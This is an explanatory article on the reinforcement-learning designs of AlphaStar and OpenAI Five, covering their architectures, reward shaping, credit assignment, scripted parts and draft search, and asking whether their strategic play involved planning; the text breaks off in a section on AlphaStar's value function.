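# AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: strategic play without explicit planning

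## The two games, the two programs and the question

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that play competitive video games. DeepMind, an AI company in London owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a war game for two players. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a game for two teams of five. Both programs are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They played an enormous number of games, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusted the networks to make actions that had led to reward more likely. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions of Dota 2, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on StarCraft II's official server.

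Earlier programs such as Deep Blue in chess and AlphaGo in Go relied on search. Before each move, they tried out continuations on an internal copy of the game and compared the results. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not search during a game, although StarCraft II and Dota 2 both reward decisions whose effects appear only minutes later. Their success raised the question of whether good strategy requires simulating the consequences of one's actions.

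### The games

In StarCraft II both players act at the same time, without turns. Each starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, on buildings that produce ground troops and aircraft, and on research that unlocks stronger units. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so they have to send units to scout what the opponent is building. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, according to Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, and an early choice of what to build may not have visible consequences until the armies meet much later. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar*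 post (October 2019) compares the units to rock-paper-scissors because each type beats some and loses to others. The right choice therefore depends on what the opponent is building out of sight.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the other team's corner. Each player controls a single character, called a hero, with unique abilities, and does not build a base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, stream steadily towards the enemy base, with defensive towers in the way. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and buy items that make them stronger. Teammates share what they see, and fog hides the rest of the map. A game takes about 45 minutes. The teams choose their heroes beforehand from a pool of 117. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement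 Learning* that OpenAI Five could handle 17 of these heroes. They also left out a few items that let one player control several units.

StarCraft players separate "macro", the large-scale management of the economy, from "micro", the control of individual units in a fight. Strategy in the ordinary sense covers macro and more, including which army to build, when to found a second base, and when to attack or stay at home. In Dota 2, it covers which heroes to choose, which part of the map to contest, and whether the team should gather to attack a tower or spread out to collect gold. According to OpenAI (2018), heroes who group up to attack a tower sacrifice gold they could have earned in the meantime. Unit control depends on aim and timing, for example when pulling a wounded soldier out of range just before it dies. A program with fast and exact control can beat a player with a better plan, so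 a win is not in itself evidence of strategy.

### The two projects, 2017 to 2019

- March 2017: OpenAI's first Dota agent beat scripted opponents but could not cope with human ones.
- August 2017: DeepMind and Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, released a research version of the game. The first learning agents of Vinyals and colleagues reached novice level in small exercises and made no significant progress in the full game. On 11 August a one-against-one Dota bot beat the professional Dendi on stage; it had learned, according to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), without imitation or tree search.
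- June 2018: OpenAI presented OpenAI Five, which played all five heroes of a team and had begun to beat amateurs. The training run behind the final version started on 30 June.
- August 2018: OpenAI Five won a match against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally, as OpenAI's benchmark report (2018) records. Later that month it lost both of its games at Dota's yearly championship, which OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes.
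- December 2018: AlphaStar, so far able to play only Protoss, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa behind closed doors. DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* post (January 2019) made this public and also reported that MaNa had won an exhibition game against a newer version, which had to move the game camera as people do.
- April 2019: OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team OG, on 13 April. Two days later OpenAI (2019) announced its retirement as a competitor and a last public trial, in which anyone could play against it online from 18 to 21 April.
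- July to October 2019: AlphaStar, now playing all three races, met human players anonymously on the official server. DeepMind announced its Grandmaster rating on 30 October, together with a paper in *Nature*.
- December 2019: OpenAI published the paper by Berner and colleagues, *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning*; a later version carries the date March 2021.

### Why search is hard here

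A chess program can search ahead because the whole board is visible, code can apply the rules quickly, and the opponent waits for its move. None of these conditions holds in StarCraft II or Dota 2.

The most often cited obstacle is the number of possible actions. A chess position allows about 35 moves and a Go position about 250. In StarCraft II, an action combines a command, any subset of the player's units, a target and a delay, which gives about 10^26 choices at each step, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Looking two steps ahead would mean considering about 10^52 combinations. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. It acted on every fourth frame at 30 frames per second, so a 45-minute game involved about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a game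 of chess.

But these figures depend heavily on how the designers encode an action. The 2017 StarCraft paper gave about 10^8 for a different interface to the same game, and the *Nature* paper notes that distinct actions often have similar or even identical effects. The size of the action space makes exhaustive search hopeless, but a search could still consider only a few promising actions.

Simulation speed is harder to overcome. OpenAI says one frame of Dota 2 takes milliseconds to compute, while engines for chess or Go need nanoseconds. At one millisecond per frame, simulating one minute of play on one copy of the game takes 1.8 seconds, during which a program that acts every 0.13 seconds must make thirteen more decisions. The fog of war is another obstacle, because a simulation has to start from a complete position, and a player who cannot see the enemy base does not have one. The program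 would have to guess many possible enemy positions, simulate from each, and also predict an opponent who is guessing too. Chance adds little to this uncertainty, since StarCraft II is almost deterministic, with small random variations in weapon speed and in the order of updates.

Earlier StarCraft programs had combined search with hand-written rules, and none had beaten a professional. AlphaStar's designers write that it "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". This is a practical reason for leaving search out, and it leaves open whether search with a good model would have made the program stronger.

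### Terms

A *policy* is a function that turns what a program has observed so far into probabilities over its next action. In symbols, π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability of action a given all observations up to time t. In both programs the policy is a neural network. To play, the program feeds the newest observation into the network, draws an action from the resulting probabilities, and repeats.

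The network needs to remember earlier observations, since a building that a scout saw two minutes ago may be hidden by the fog again. Both programs do this with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries its internal memory from one time step to the next. The new memory is a function of the old memory and the new observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and training determines what information f keeps.

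A *value function* is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from the present situation. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a value of 0.6 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of winning if draws never happen. Training makes an action more probable when the play that follows it turns out better than the value function predicted. AlphaStar did not need its value function during matches. OpenAI Five relied on *self-play*, which means training against current or past copies of oneself, and AlphaStar used an extended form with several kinds of opponent.

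Both programs are *model-free*, meaning that they trained on the outcomes of play without a model that predicts how an action will change the game. A *world model* is a representation from which one can make such predictions. A value function provides much less, since it may rate a position as bad without containing any information about what will go wrong. The term "model-free" covers the training method and the parts that the designers put in, but not what the network's weights came to contain. Training on wins and losses could in principle produce something that works as a world model, because predicting the game helps a program win.

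### Three routes to the same action

Suppose a player's scout enters the enemy base and sees a Stargate, a Protoss building that produces only flying units. The player then starts building anti-air defences at home. At least three different processes could produce this behaviour.

One is *explicit planning*, also called search or look-ahead, in which a program decides what to do by using a model to predict the results of several candidate actions and comparing them at that moment. For example, a program might start from its best guess at the current position and run the model forward three times, once with anti-air defences, once with more ground troops and once with an immediate attack. In the run with ground troops, aircraft arrive after two minutes and kill the workers. In the run with the attack, the army dies in front of the enemy base. With the defences, the base holds, so the program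 builds them. An observer could print out the candidates and their scores to see why the program chose defences. OpenAI used a procedure of this kind to choose heroes before its games, but not during play. The drafting program that Berner and colleagues describe picked the hero that left the best estimated chance of winning after the opponents' most damaging replies. With 17 heroes, only 4,900,896 pairings of teams are possible, few enough to score in advance.

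*Implicit planning* means that a network with no built-in search procedure represents future events, compares them and acts on the result. Here, seeing the Stargate would change the LSTM's memory so that one pattern of activity stands for aircraft over undefended workers and another for the same aircraft running into defences. The layers that produce the action would then favour building defences because the second outcome is better. This comparison would have emerged in training, without a programmer writing it. Prediction alone doesn't meet the definition. A network might encode that aircraft are coming only as part of its description of the present, as dark clouds carry information about rain. For planning, the represented future must vary with the action under consideration, and the choice must depend on the difference.

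The remaining possibility is a *learned habit*, a response to a kind of situation that training has reinforced, produced without comparing alternatives. In training, the policy encountered many Stargates. Games in which it then built defences went better than the value function had predicted, and games in which it didn't went worse, so the updates made it increasingly likely to build defences after seeing a Stargate. On this account, nothing in the network represents the arrival of aircraft when the program plays; the habit comes from earlier training games in which aircraft did arrive. The habit can depend on the time, the player's own army and much else, but it can form only if the training games include aircraft. Vinyals and colleagues point out that a policy which has learned to fight with ground units will hardly ever discover good air play by trial and error, because its first clumsy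 attempts with aircraft lose. If all its training partners are stuck in the same way, the policy can't learn a habit of defending against aircraft.

An observer cannot tell from the action alone which of these processes produced it. Unusual cases are more informative. If the scout also sees that the opponent has no gas left and so cannot build any aircraft, a planner with a good model saves its money, while a program following a simple habit builds the defences anyway. Even this test is imperfect, because a habit formed over sufficiently varied games may include the exception, and a planner with a poor model may miss it. Berner and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own program. When its heroes attacked a tower, the researchers could not tell from the play whether the program was planning to destroy the tower or only dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

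### The question and two readings

Neither program planned explicitly during a game, so the dispute is over what the networks had learned to do instead, and whether it counts as strategy. On one reading, the 2019 results show that large-scale training produces genuine long-range strategy without search, perhaps because the networks learned to plan implicitly. OpenAI had claimed in 2018 that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning", and DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's first victories to better strategic decisions as well as better unit control.

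On the other reading, the programs executed a huge stock of learned habits with great precision, which is enough to beat most people most of the time but falls short of working out what to do. A comment that Packt Hub (2019) reprinted after the match against OG compared OpenAI Five to an insect, which can handle even unexpected events by instinct but cannot quickly learn a new skill. According to Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team*, the program still favoured short-term strategies and people remained better at long-term decisions. These objections are separate, because a program made entirely of habits might still make excellent long-term decisions. Strategy would then not require simulation, even if the insect comparison were exactly right.

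## How OpenAI Five was trained and how it chose its actions

### From observation to action

During a match, OpenAI Five received a new observation and sampled an action 7.5 times a second for each of its five heroes. Each observation was a set of about 16,000 values rather than an image of the screen. These values included the position, health, attack damage, speed and similar properties of up to 189 units, including heroes, creeps and buildings, as well as details of the heroes' items and abilities. Berner and colleagues limited the data to what a human player could find out, but the network received all of it at every step, while a person has to move around the map and click through menus to see it.

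Some of the input values described the recent past. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, the input kept repeating the hero's last visible state, along with the time since it was last seen. The network therefore did not have to store in its own memory where an enemy had been ten seconds earlier. Each unit's entry also contained its health over the last 16 steps.

Several layers compressed the 16,000 values into a single vector, added information about which hero the network was controlling, and passed the result to an LSTM with 4,096 units. The LSTM accounted for 84 per cent of the network's 158,502,815 parameters. Each hero had its own copy of the network, with identical weights but a separate memory. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the heroes had no explicit communication channel, but the final design included a limited link between the copies. Before the LSTM, a pooling step combined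 a quarter of the vector across all five, so each copy could respond to small differences in the others' inputs but could not read their memories. Heroes converged on a tower because the same weights were processing almost the same information.

One of the network's outputs was a set of probabilities for the main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Hand-written filters first removed actions that were impossible at that moment, such as casting a spell that was still recharging. In the games against OG, an average of 8.1 main actions remained. Other outputs selected a target among the 189 units, a point on a nine-by-nine grid and a delay of up to three frames. The game kept running while the network computed, so an action based on one observation took effect only when the next one arrived. The program could respond to a surprise after 167 to 267 milliseconds.

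The program did not simulate future states of the game at any point in this procedure. The network ranked the available actions by giving each a probability, which it computed in a single pass from the current input and the LSTM's memory. It also estimated the value of the current situation, but this estimate was used in training and not to choose actions.

The design also had no separate component for storing a plan. OpenAI's researchers had expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an upper level selects a goal lasting perhaps a minute and a lower level carries it out, but OpenAI reported in 2019 that greater scale had been enough. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in the program's internal states. They likewise stress that it had no explicit "macro-actions", single choices that stand for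 long sequences of moves. A one-minute attack on a tower took about 450 separate decisions per hero, connected only by the LSTM's memory and the situation on the map.

### Learning from self-play

OpenAI Five learned through self-play, starting from random weights, without search or recordings of human games. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, used search during training to produce better games to learn from.

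Tens of thousands of processor cores ran games of Dota 2 in parallel. The latest version of the network played against itself in 80 per cent of the games and against an older version in the other 20 per cent. Berner and colleagues included the older versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program learns to beat its latest version but loses the ability to handle other styles. Each old version had a score that fell when the current one beat it, so versions that still won were chosen as opponents more often.

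After 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, the machines sent data from the unfinished games to a central group of graphics processors, which adjusted the weights. The games then continued with the new weights.

The rule for adjusting them was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had introduced. PPO starts from an estimate Â of each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. It raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the others, but limits how far one batch of data can push the policy. If k is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

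min( k·Â, clip(k, 0.8, 1.2)·Â ),

where "clip" replaces any k below 0.8 by 0.8 and any k above 1.2 by 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 10 per cent and worked well. Raising it to 12 per cent improves the objective, while raising it further gains nothing until new games confirm the result. The limit matters because advantage estimates are noisy. On seven simulated robot tasks, where random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any. Their objective also contains a term that trains the value function and a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, so that it continues to try alternatives.

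Self-play alone would have left parts of the game unexplored. Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, killed early versions of the system whenever they approached, and by the time later versions were strong enough to kill it, they had learned to stay away. The researchers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes almost none. At another stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, one of the paths that creeps follow between the two bases. This brought quick rewards from fights but gave up the resources of the other lanes, so the researchers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. They also varied the heroes, their starting strength and their items. The random items were the only part of the system that used data from human games.

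By its match against OG, the program had accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months. Berner and colleagues put the computation at 770±50 PFlops/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations (one PFlops/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day). This figure covers only the processors that adjusted the weights, which made up roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Running the network in the training games cost about as much, and so did running the games themselves. The figure also leaves out work done before the last restart, and Berner and colleagues advise readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

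### Rewards

A reward for winning alone would have given the network one piece of feedback after some 20,000 decisions. The researchers added rewards for events that Dota players generally consider good or bad, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Some of them were:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---:|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | +6 | every hero on the team |
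| Destroying an outermost tower | +2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Each unit of gold gained | +0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Each point of experience gained | +0.002 | the hero concerned |

Killing an enemy hero carried a reward of −0.6. Kills already bring a lot of gold and experience, and the deduction kept the total reward from becoming too large. The program received two-thirds of the reward for a building gradually, as the building lost health, and the rest when it was destroyed.

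The researchers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from these amounts, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. Because heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect rewards faster, the researchers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. At the start of a game, gaining about 830 gold for each hero was worth as much as winning, and after half an hour it took nearly 3,900.

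A third adjustment, *team spirit*, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, worth a reward of 0.6, while its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.456 and each teammate receives 0.036. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.12. Training began with τ at 0.3 because a hero learns to fight more easily when its reward depends mainly on its own actions. It ended with τ at 1, which makes it worthwhile for a hero to sacrifice for the team.

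The shaped rewards supplied some strategic knowledge in advance. The network did not have to discover from wins and losses that towers matter, because an attack earned reward as soon as a tower lost health. It still had to learn when an attack was worth the gold its heroes would miss elsewhere, which the reward values alone did not determine. Berner and colleagues also tested training on wins and losses alone, which was much slower.

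### How credit reaches back over minutes

Many strategic decisions pay off long after the 34 seconds of play that the machines sent for training at a time. The value function made it possible to learn from them anyway. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the method that OpenAI Five used to estimate advantages. It starts from the change in prospects at each step,

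δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward received at that step, V(sₜ) is the value function's estimate before it, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the estimate after it. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the heroes gather near a poorly defended tower, they may earn no reward at first. But if similar positions led to a destroyed tower in earlier games, V rises, perhaps from 1.0 to 1.2. δ is then about +0.2, and training makes the moves that brought the heroes together more likely without waiting for the tower to fall.

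The advantage estimate adds up such changes over the following steps,

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

with λ = 0.95 for OpenAI Five. The weights halve about every 1.8 seconds, and a change 13 seconds later counts for only 0.6 per cent. A reward five minutes away therefore has practically no direct effect on the estimate. It can reach the original action only by having already raised the value of the positions that the action leads to.

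The value function learns this backwards in time. When a tower falls, training raises the value of the positions shortly before it. In later games, a segment may end in one of those positions, and training then uses that position's estimated value in place of the rewards that come after the segment. This raises the value of still earlier positions. Since a segment covers 34 seconds, a reward needs at least nine such stages to affect the value of positions five minutes earlier, but the program played enough games to repeat the process many times. The method can therefore produce a habit that serves a goal several minutes away, whether or not the network also learned to predict the tower's fall.

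The training method depends on an accurate value function. If the function gives good and bad preparations the same value, the good ones receive no extra credit. Schulman and colleagues note that setting λ below 1 introduces systematic errors when the value function is wrong. Gwern (2018), a writer who commented on OpenAI Five's August 2018 matches in an online forum, thought that its training method "should make it very hard to learn very long-range planning". He suspected that this was why OpenAI Five concentrated on the early game, though he acknowledged that an early attack might be the best strategy.

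Memory had a tighter limit. An LSTM learns what to store when training traces the effects of its earlier states on its later outputs, but OpenAI Five's training traced these effects through only 16 steps, about two seconds. It could not directly correct a failure to store something three minutes earlier. The LSTM could still hold information for longer than two seconds, because its memory carried over from one group of 16 steps to the next. In principle, the value function could also help it learn to do so. Information that predicts a distant reward improves the value estimate immediately, so training could reinforce storing it in each group of 16 steps.

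The discount factor determines how much distant rewards count in the first place. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A reward t seconds away has the weight γ^(t/T), which is very close to e^(−t/H). For a horizon of 840 seconds, 1 − γ is 0.133/840, or about 0.00016, so γ is 0.99984. Five minutes contain 2,250 decisions, and 0.99984 multiplied by itself that many times is about 0.70. The weights for three horizons that OpenAI used are:

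| Horizon | γ | Reward 1 minute away | 5 minutes away | 10 minutes away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 seconds | 0.99778 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 72% | 19% | 4% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 93% | 70% | 49% |

Rewards beyond the horizon therefore still count. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a reward 20 minutes away keeps about a quarter of its weight. OpenAI Five started training with a horizon of 60 seconds and ended with one of 840. A short horizon makes early learning easier because the outcome of a distant event depends on thousands of other actions, which make the effect of any single action hard to detect. Lengthening the horizon of an already skilled version raised its win rate.

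These figures describe what the training rewarded. They do not mean that the program looked 14 minutes ahead during a match, because γ is not used to choose actions. Policies trained with horizons of 60 and 840 seconds perform the same computation at each step, with different weights.

### The scripted parts

Hand-written rules made some decisions that human players make themselves:

- **Buying items.** Each hero bought its permanent items in a fixed order. A simple rule replaced consumable items, such as those that restore health, until a certain time in the game.
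- **Improving abilities.** Every hero has four spells, and a fixed schedule determined which one to strengthen at each level.
- **Swapping items.** A hero can use only six of the items it carries. A rule kept roughly the most valuable six ready.
- **The courier.** Rules controlled the unit that delivers items from the shop to the heroes.

After the defeats of August 2018, OpenAI listed removing the remaining scripts as one of its next steps. The network took over control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. When the researchers first made this switch all at once, the network used buyback worse than the script had, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which every player misused it, so they made the switch gradually instead. The four scripts in the list remained to the end because the program had reached a superhuman level with them.

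The network still controlled movement, fighting, spells and the use of items, and therefore when to attack and which part of the map to contest. But it could not buy different items to counter an unusual opponent, so its games provide no evidence about whether a network without search can learn that part of Dota strategy.

One script used a prediction to decide which hero should buy items that benefit the whole team. Human teams usually leave these items to the players who will end the game with the fewest resources, so the script chose the buyer using the network's estimate of each hero's final rank in wealth. It did not compare what would happen if different heroes bought the item.

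### The draft

OpenAI Five's network trained on random line-ups and did not learn to choose heroes. OpenAI used a separate search program for the draft, in which the two teams take turns choosing heroes.

The search needed a score for every possible pair of teams. The network already had an output that estimated its chance of winning, which the researchers had added to study how it evaluated the game. At the start, games differ almost only in their line-ups, so this estimate effectively rates the two teams. In 2018, OpenAI constructed an artificial first frame for each of about 11 million pairings, a number consistent with a pool of 18 heroes, and recorded the estimates. The final pool of 17 heroes gives 17!/(5!·12!) × 12!/(5!·7!) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896 pairings.

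The drafting program used *minimax*, the principle behind classical chess programs. It worked backwards from the completed line-ups and assumed that the opponents would always make the reply most damaging to it. Suppose each side has one choice left and the program chooses first. If it takes the hero Sniper, the opponents' possible replies leave it with winning chances of 70, 61 or 48 per cent. If it takes Gyrocopter, they leave it with 58, 57 or 55. Minimax rates each hero by its worst outcome, 48 for Sniper and 55 for Gyrocopter, so the program picks Gyrocopter. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its own winning chances rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after the human team's first choice, which means that the search had found a better choice for the humans than the one they made.

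This draft search is explicit planning. The program's model of the draft was exact, because the rules determine who chooses next and which heroes remain. It represented the game that followed with a single number per line-up, learned from games in which OpenAI Five controlled both sides. That number could be inaccurate when people played a hero differently, as they did with Riki, one of OG's picks. The search also depended on the small hero pool, since the full set of 117 heroes allows about 2 × 10^16 pairings of line-ups. Irpan (2019), in a blog post the day after the match, pointed out that the full set would make this brute-force method impractical and require a learned one.

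The draft could greatly change the program's estimated chance of winning. In its match against strong players in August 2018, it estimated a 95 per cent chance in the first game, after drafting its own team, and 2.9 per cent in the third, for which the audience had deliberately chosen it a bad team. It won the first and lost the third. The claim that OpenAI Five did no planning holds only for its play once a game had begun, because it chose its heroes by search in the match against OG. But the draft cannot account for all of the program's strength. Between October 2018 and January 2019, it beat two professional teams, Team Lithium and SG Esports, in games with line-ups fixed in advance.

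## How AlphaStar was trained and how it chose its actions

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning, which also drew on human games. OpenAI Five started from random weights. During a match, both programs chose their actions just by running a trained network at each step. The AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster consisted of three such networks, one for each race.

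### From observation to action

AlphaStar's network received a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with properties such as type, owner, health and position. It also received a map of 128 by 128 cells, showing ground height and where it was possible to build, and single values such as the minerals in stock and the time elapsed. In the interface that Vinyals and colleagues used, enemy buildings stayed on the list after fog covered them again, but enemy troops disappeared from it. The network therefore had to keep any information it needed about a hidden army in its own memory, whereas OpenAI Five's input kept repeating an enemy hero's last visible state.

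The list passes through a *transformer*, a kind of network that revises its description of each item using all the others, so the entry for a worker can reflect the attacker standing next to it. AlphaStar also copies a short summary of each unit into the matching cell of the map so later layers can relate units to terrain. Everything then goes to the LSTM. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a set of notes on the published design, lists three LSTM layers of 384 hidden units each, far fewer than the 4,096 in OpenAI Five.

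From the LSTM's output, the network puts together an action piece by piece. It chooses an action type, such as building a missile turret, and then the delay until it will receive another observation. Next, it decides whether the order should wait behind the orders a unit already has, which units should carry it out, and which unit or point on the map is the target. Each choice becomes an input to the following ones:

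π(a | s) = π(type | s) · π(delay | s, type) · π(queue | s, type, delay) · π(units | s, type, delay, queue) · π(target | s, and all the earlier choices),

where s stands for all observations and actions so far. If the network drew the parts independently, it might order soldiers to build the turret. Drawing them in sequence avoids such combinations, and the network never has to list the 10^26 complete actions.

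The network selects up to 64 units by pointing to entries in the list one after another, whereas people have to find a unit on the screen and click on it. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) argues that this difference made learning much easier. Liu, a researcher at Nanjing University who rebuilt a small version of the program, compared the two interfaces on an exercise in building up a Protoss economy. By his count, clicking allowed about two billion times as many combinations. Training made progress with the list but not with clicking. The list mainly helps with control, because it does not indicate what to build or when to attack.

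The delay between decisions averaged 370 milliseconds, so a ten-minute game contained about 1,600 decisions. A delay could last several seconds, and the network received nothing until it ended. A long delay is safe only if nothing urgent happens during it, but the network could choose one without predicting this, simply from a habit of waiting longer in quiet situations. Queued orders also specify future actions. If a worker has orders to build a turret and then return to the minerals, the next observation lists those orders, so the network does not need to remember them.

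This procedure never generates a future state of the game or compares actions by their results. DeepMind's January 2019 post could suggest otherwise. Its animation of a game against MaNa displayed "considered actions" and a "predicted outcome", and its text said that after every frame the network predicted the sequence of actions for the rest of the game. But the published network outputs only the next action and its delay. Like a language model, it defines probabilities for longer sequences only by producing them one step at a time. The "considered actions" were probably options to which the policy gave some probability, and the "predicted outcome" was probably the value function's estimate.

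AlphaStar did not need that estimate to play, and it needed only 55 million of its 139 million weights during a match. Vinyals and colleagues call the approach "model-free".

### Imitating human games

The researchers first trained one policy for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. At each step of a recording, the network received the player's observation and gave probabilities for every part of the next action. Training then made the player's choice more probable. The error for a single choice is −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the player's choice, a. The error is 2.3 if that probability is 10 per cent, and 0.7 if it is 50 per cent.

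A further round of training used only 16,000 games, all won by players with very high ratings. It raised the Protoss network's win rate in Protoss-versus-Protoss games against the "elite bot", the strongest built-in opponent the researchers used, from 87 to 96 per cent. After this stage alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84 per cent of human players on the official server.

The network had reached that level without any reward for winning, only by learning what a good player would do next. Many of the players in the recordings had presumably thought ahead, and imitation can turn their planning into a learned habit. If a player imagines an air raid and builds turrets, the recording contains the turrets, and the network can learn to build them after seeing a Stargate, without representing the raid. The network may also have learned to predict some events, since anticipating them may help it guess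 a player's next action.

Different players respond to the same situation in different ways, and the researchers wanted to preserve this variety. They summarised the player's strategy in each recording with a statistic called *z*. It contained the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player made them, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received *z* as an additional input, so it could learn how players carry out one strategy rather than an average of many. The researchers set *z* to zero in 10 per cent of cases, which taught the network to play without it as well.

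### Learning from wins and losses

Next, the networks played against one another and learned by reinforcement. The main reward was the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with no discount, so a win after 40 minutes counted as much as a win after ten. For OpenAI Five, a reward ten minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one, even with the longest horizon used in training.

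AlphaStar, as Liu points out, has no planning module like AlphaGo's tree search. He suspects that its actions therefore give more weight to immediate returns than to the future, but this doesn't follow. Training a policy on the final result without a discount doesn't in itself reward early gains over later ones. The policy may still be short-sighted if training fails to connect early actions with the result.

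Making that connection was difficult. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), who reconstructed the program from its published pseudocode, report in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that training used segments of 64 decisions. At the average delay between decisions, a segment covers about 24 seconds, so a ten-minute game has about 25 segments. Only the last segment contains the result. In the others, AlphaStar learned about winning from changes in the value function's estimate. As with OpenAI Five, these changes had to spread backwards from the end of the game.

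The value function learned by a method called TD(λ). Its target for each situation combines the estimate one step later with the target for that later step:

Yₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λYₜ₊₁.

With λ = 0, the function learns only from its own next estimate. With λ = 1, it learns only from the eventual outcome, or from the estimate at the end of the segment. Suppose λ is 0.8, the next estimate is 0.2 and the game ends in a win immediately afterwards, so Yₜ₊₁ is 1. The target is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84.

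For the policy there was a further complication, because the games came from slightly older versions of the network. An action that worked for an older version may be one that the current version would hardly ever choose. A correction called V-trace reduces the influence of such actions. It uses the ratio

ρₜ = min( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π′(aₜ | sₜ), 1 ),

where π is the current policy and π′ the one that played the game. If the probability of an action has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent, the action counts half. If it has risen to 20 per cent, the action counts once and not twice.

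V-trace multiplies such ratios over successive steps when it passes credit back from later events. Even if every ratio is 0.9, only 4 per cent of the credit remains after 30 decisions. The problem is worse in StarCraft because an action has many parts, and two versions may assign different probabilities to a part that makes no difference. Vinyals and colleagues therefore updated the action type, the delay and the remaining parts separately, as though they were independent. They did not apply the correction to the value function, accepting some systematic error to reduce noise.

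They also added a method of their own, the *upgoing policy update* (UPGO), which learns from the good parts of a game even when the game ends badly. It calculates a return Gₜ by the rule

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁),

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise.

Here Q is an estimate of how well the next action turned out, computed from the reward and the value function's estimate one step later. As long as the following actions turn out at least as well as expected, UPGO keeps adding up the actual rewards from the game. At the first action that turns out worse, it stops and adds the value estimate from just before that action. The policy then changes in proportion to ρₜ(Gₜ − V(sₜ)).

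Suppose AlphaStar founds a second base and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.1. Its next action, defending the base, raises the estimate to 0.3. It then marches its army into an ambush, the estimate falls to −0.5, and it loses. Based on the final result, the return for founding the base would be −1. UPGO stops before the ambush and uses a return of 0.3 instead, so training makes founding the base more likely. This is useful for strategies that need many correct steps, which often fail at first through poor execution. The method is also biased towards optimism. Because it includes lucky stretches of play but cuts off unlucky ones, it can credit a decision that only worked because the opponent made a mistake.

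### Why the value function received hidden information

During training, the value function received both AlphaStar's observations and the opponent's, while the policy received only AlphaStar's. This was meant to separate the effect of AlphaStar's actions from the effect of things it could not know.

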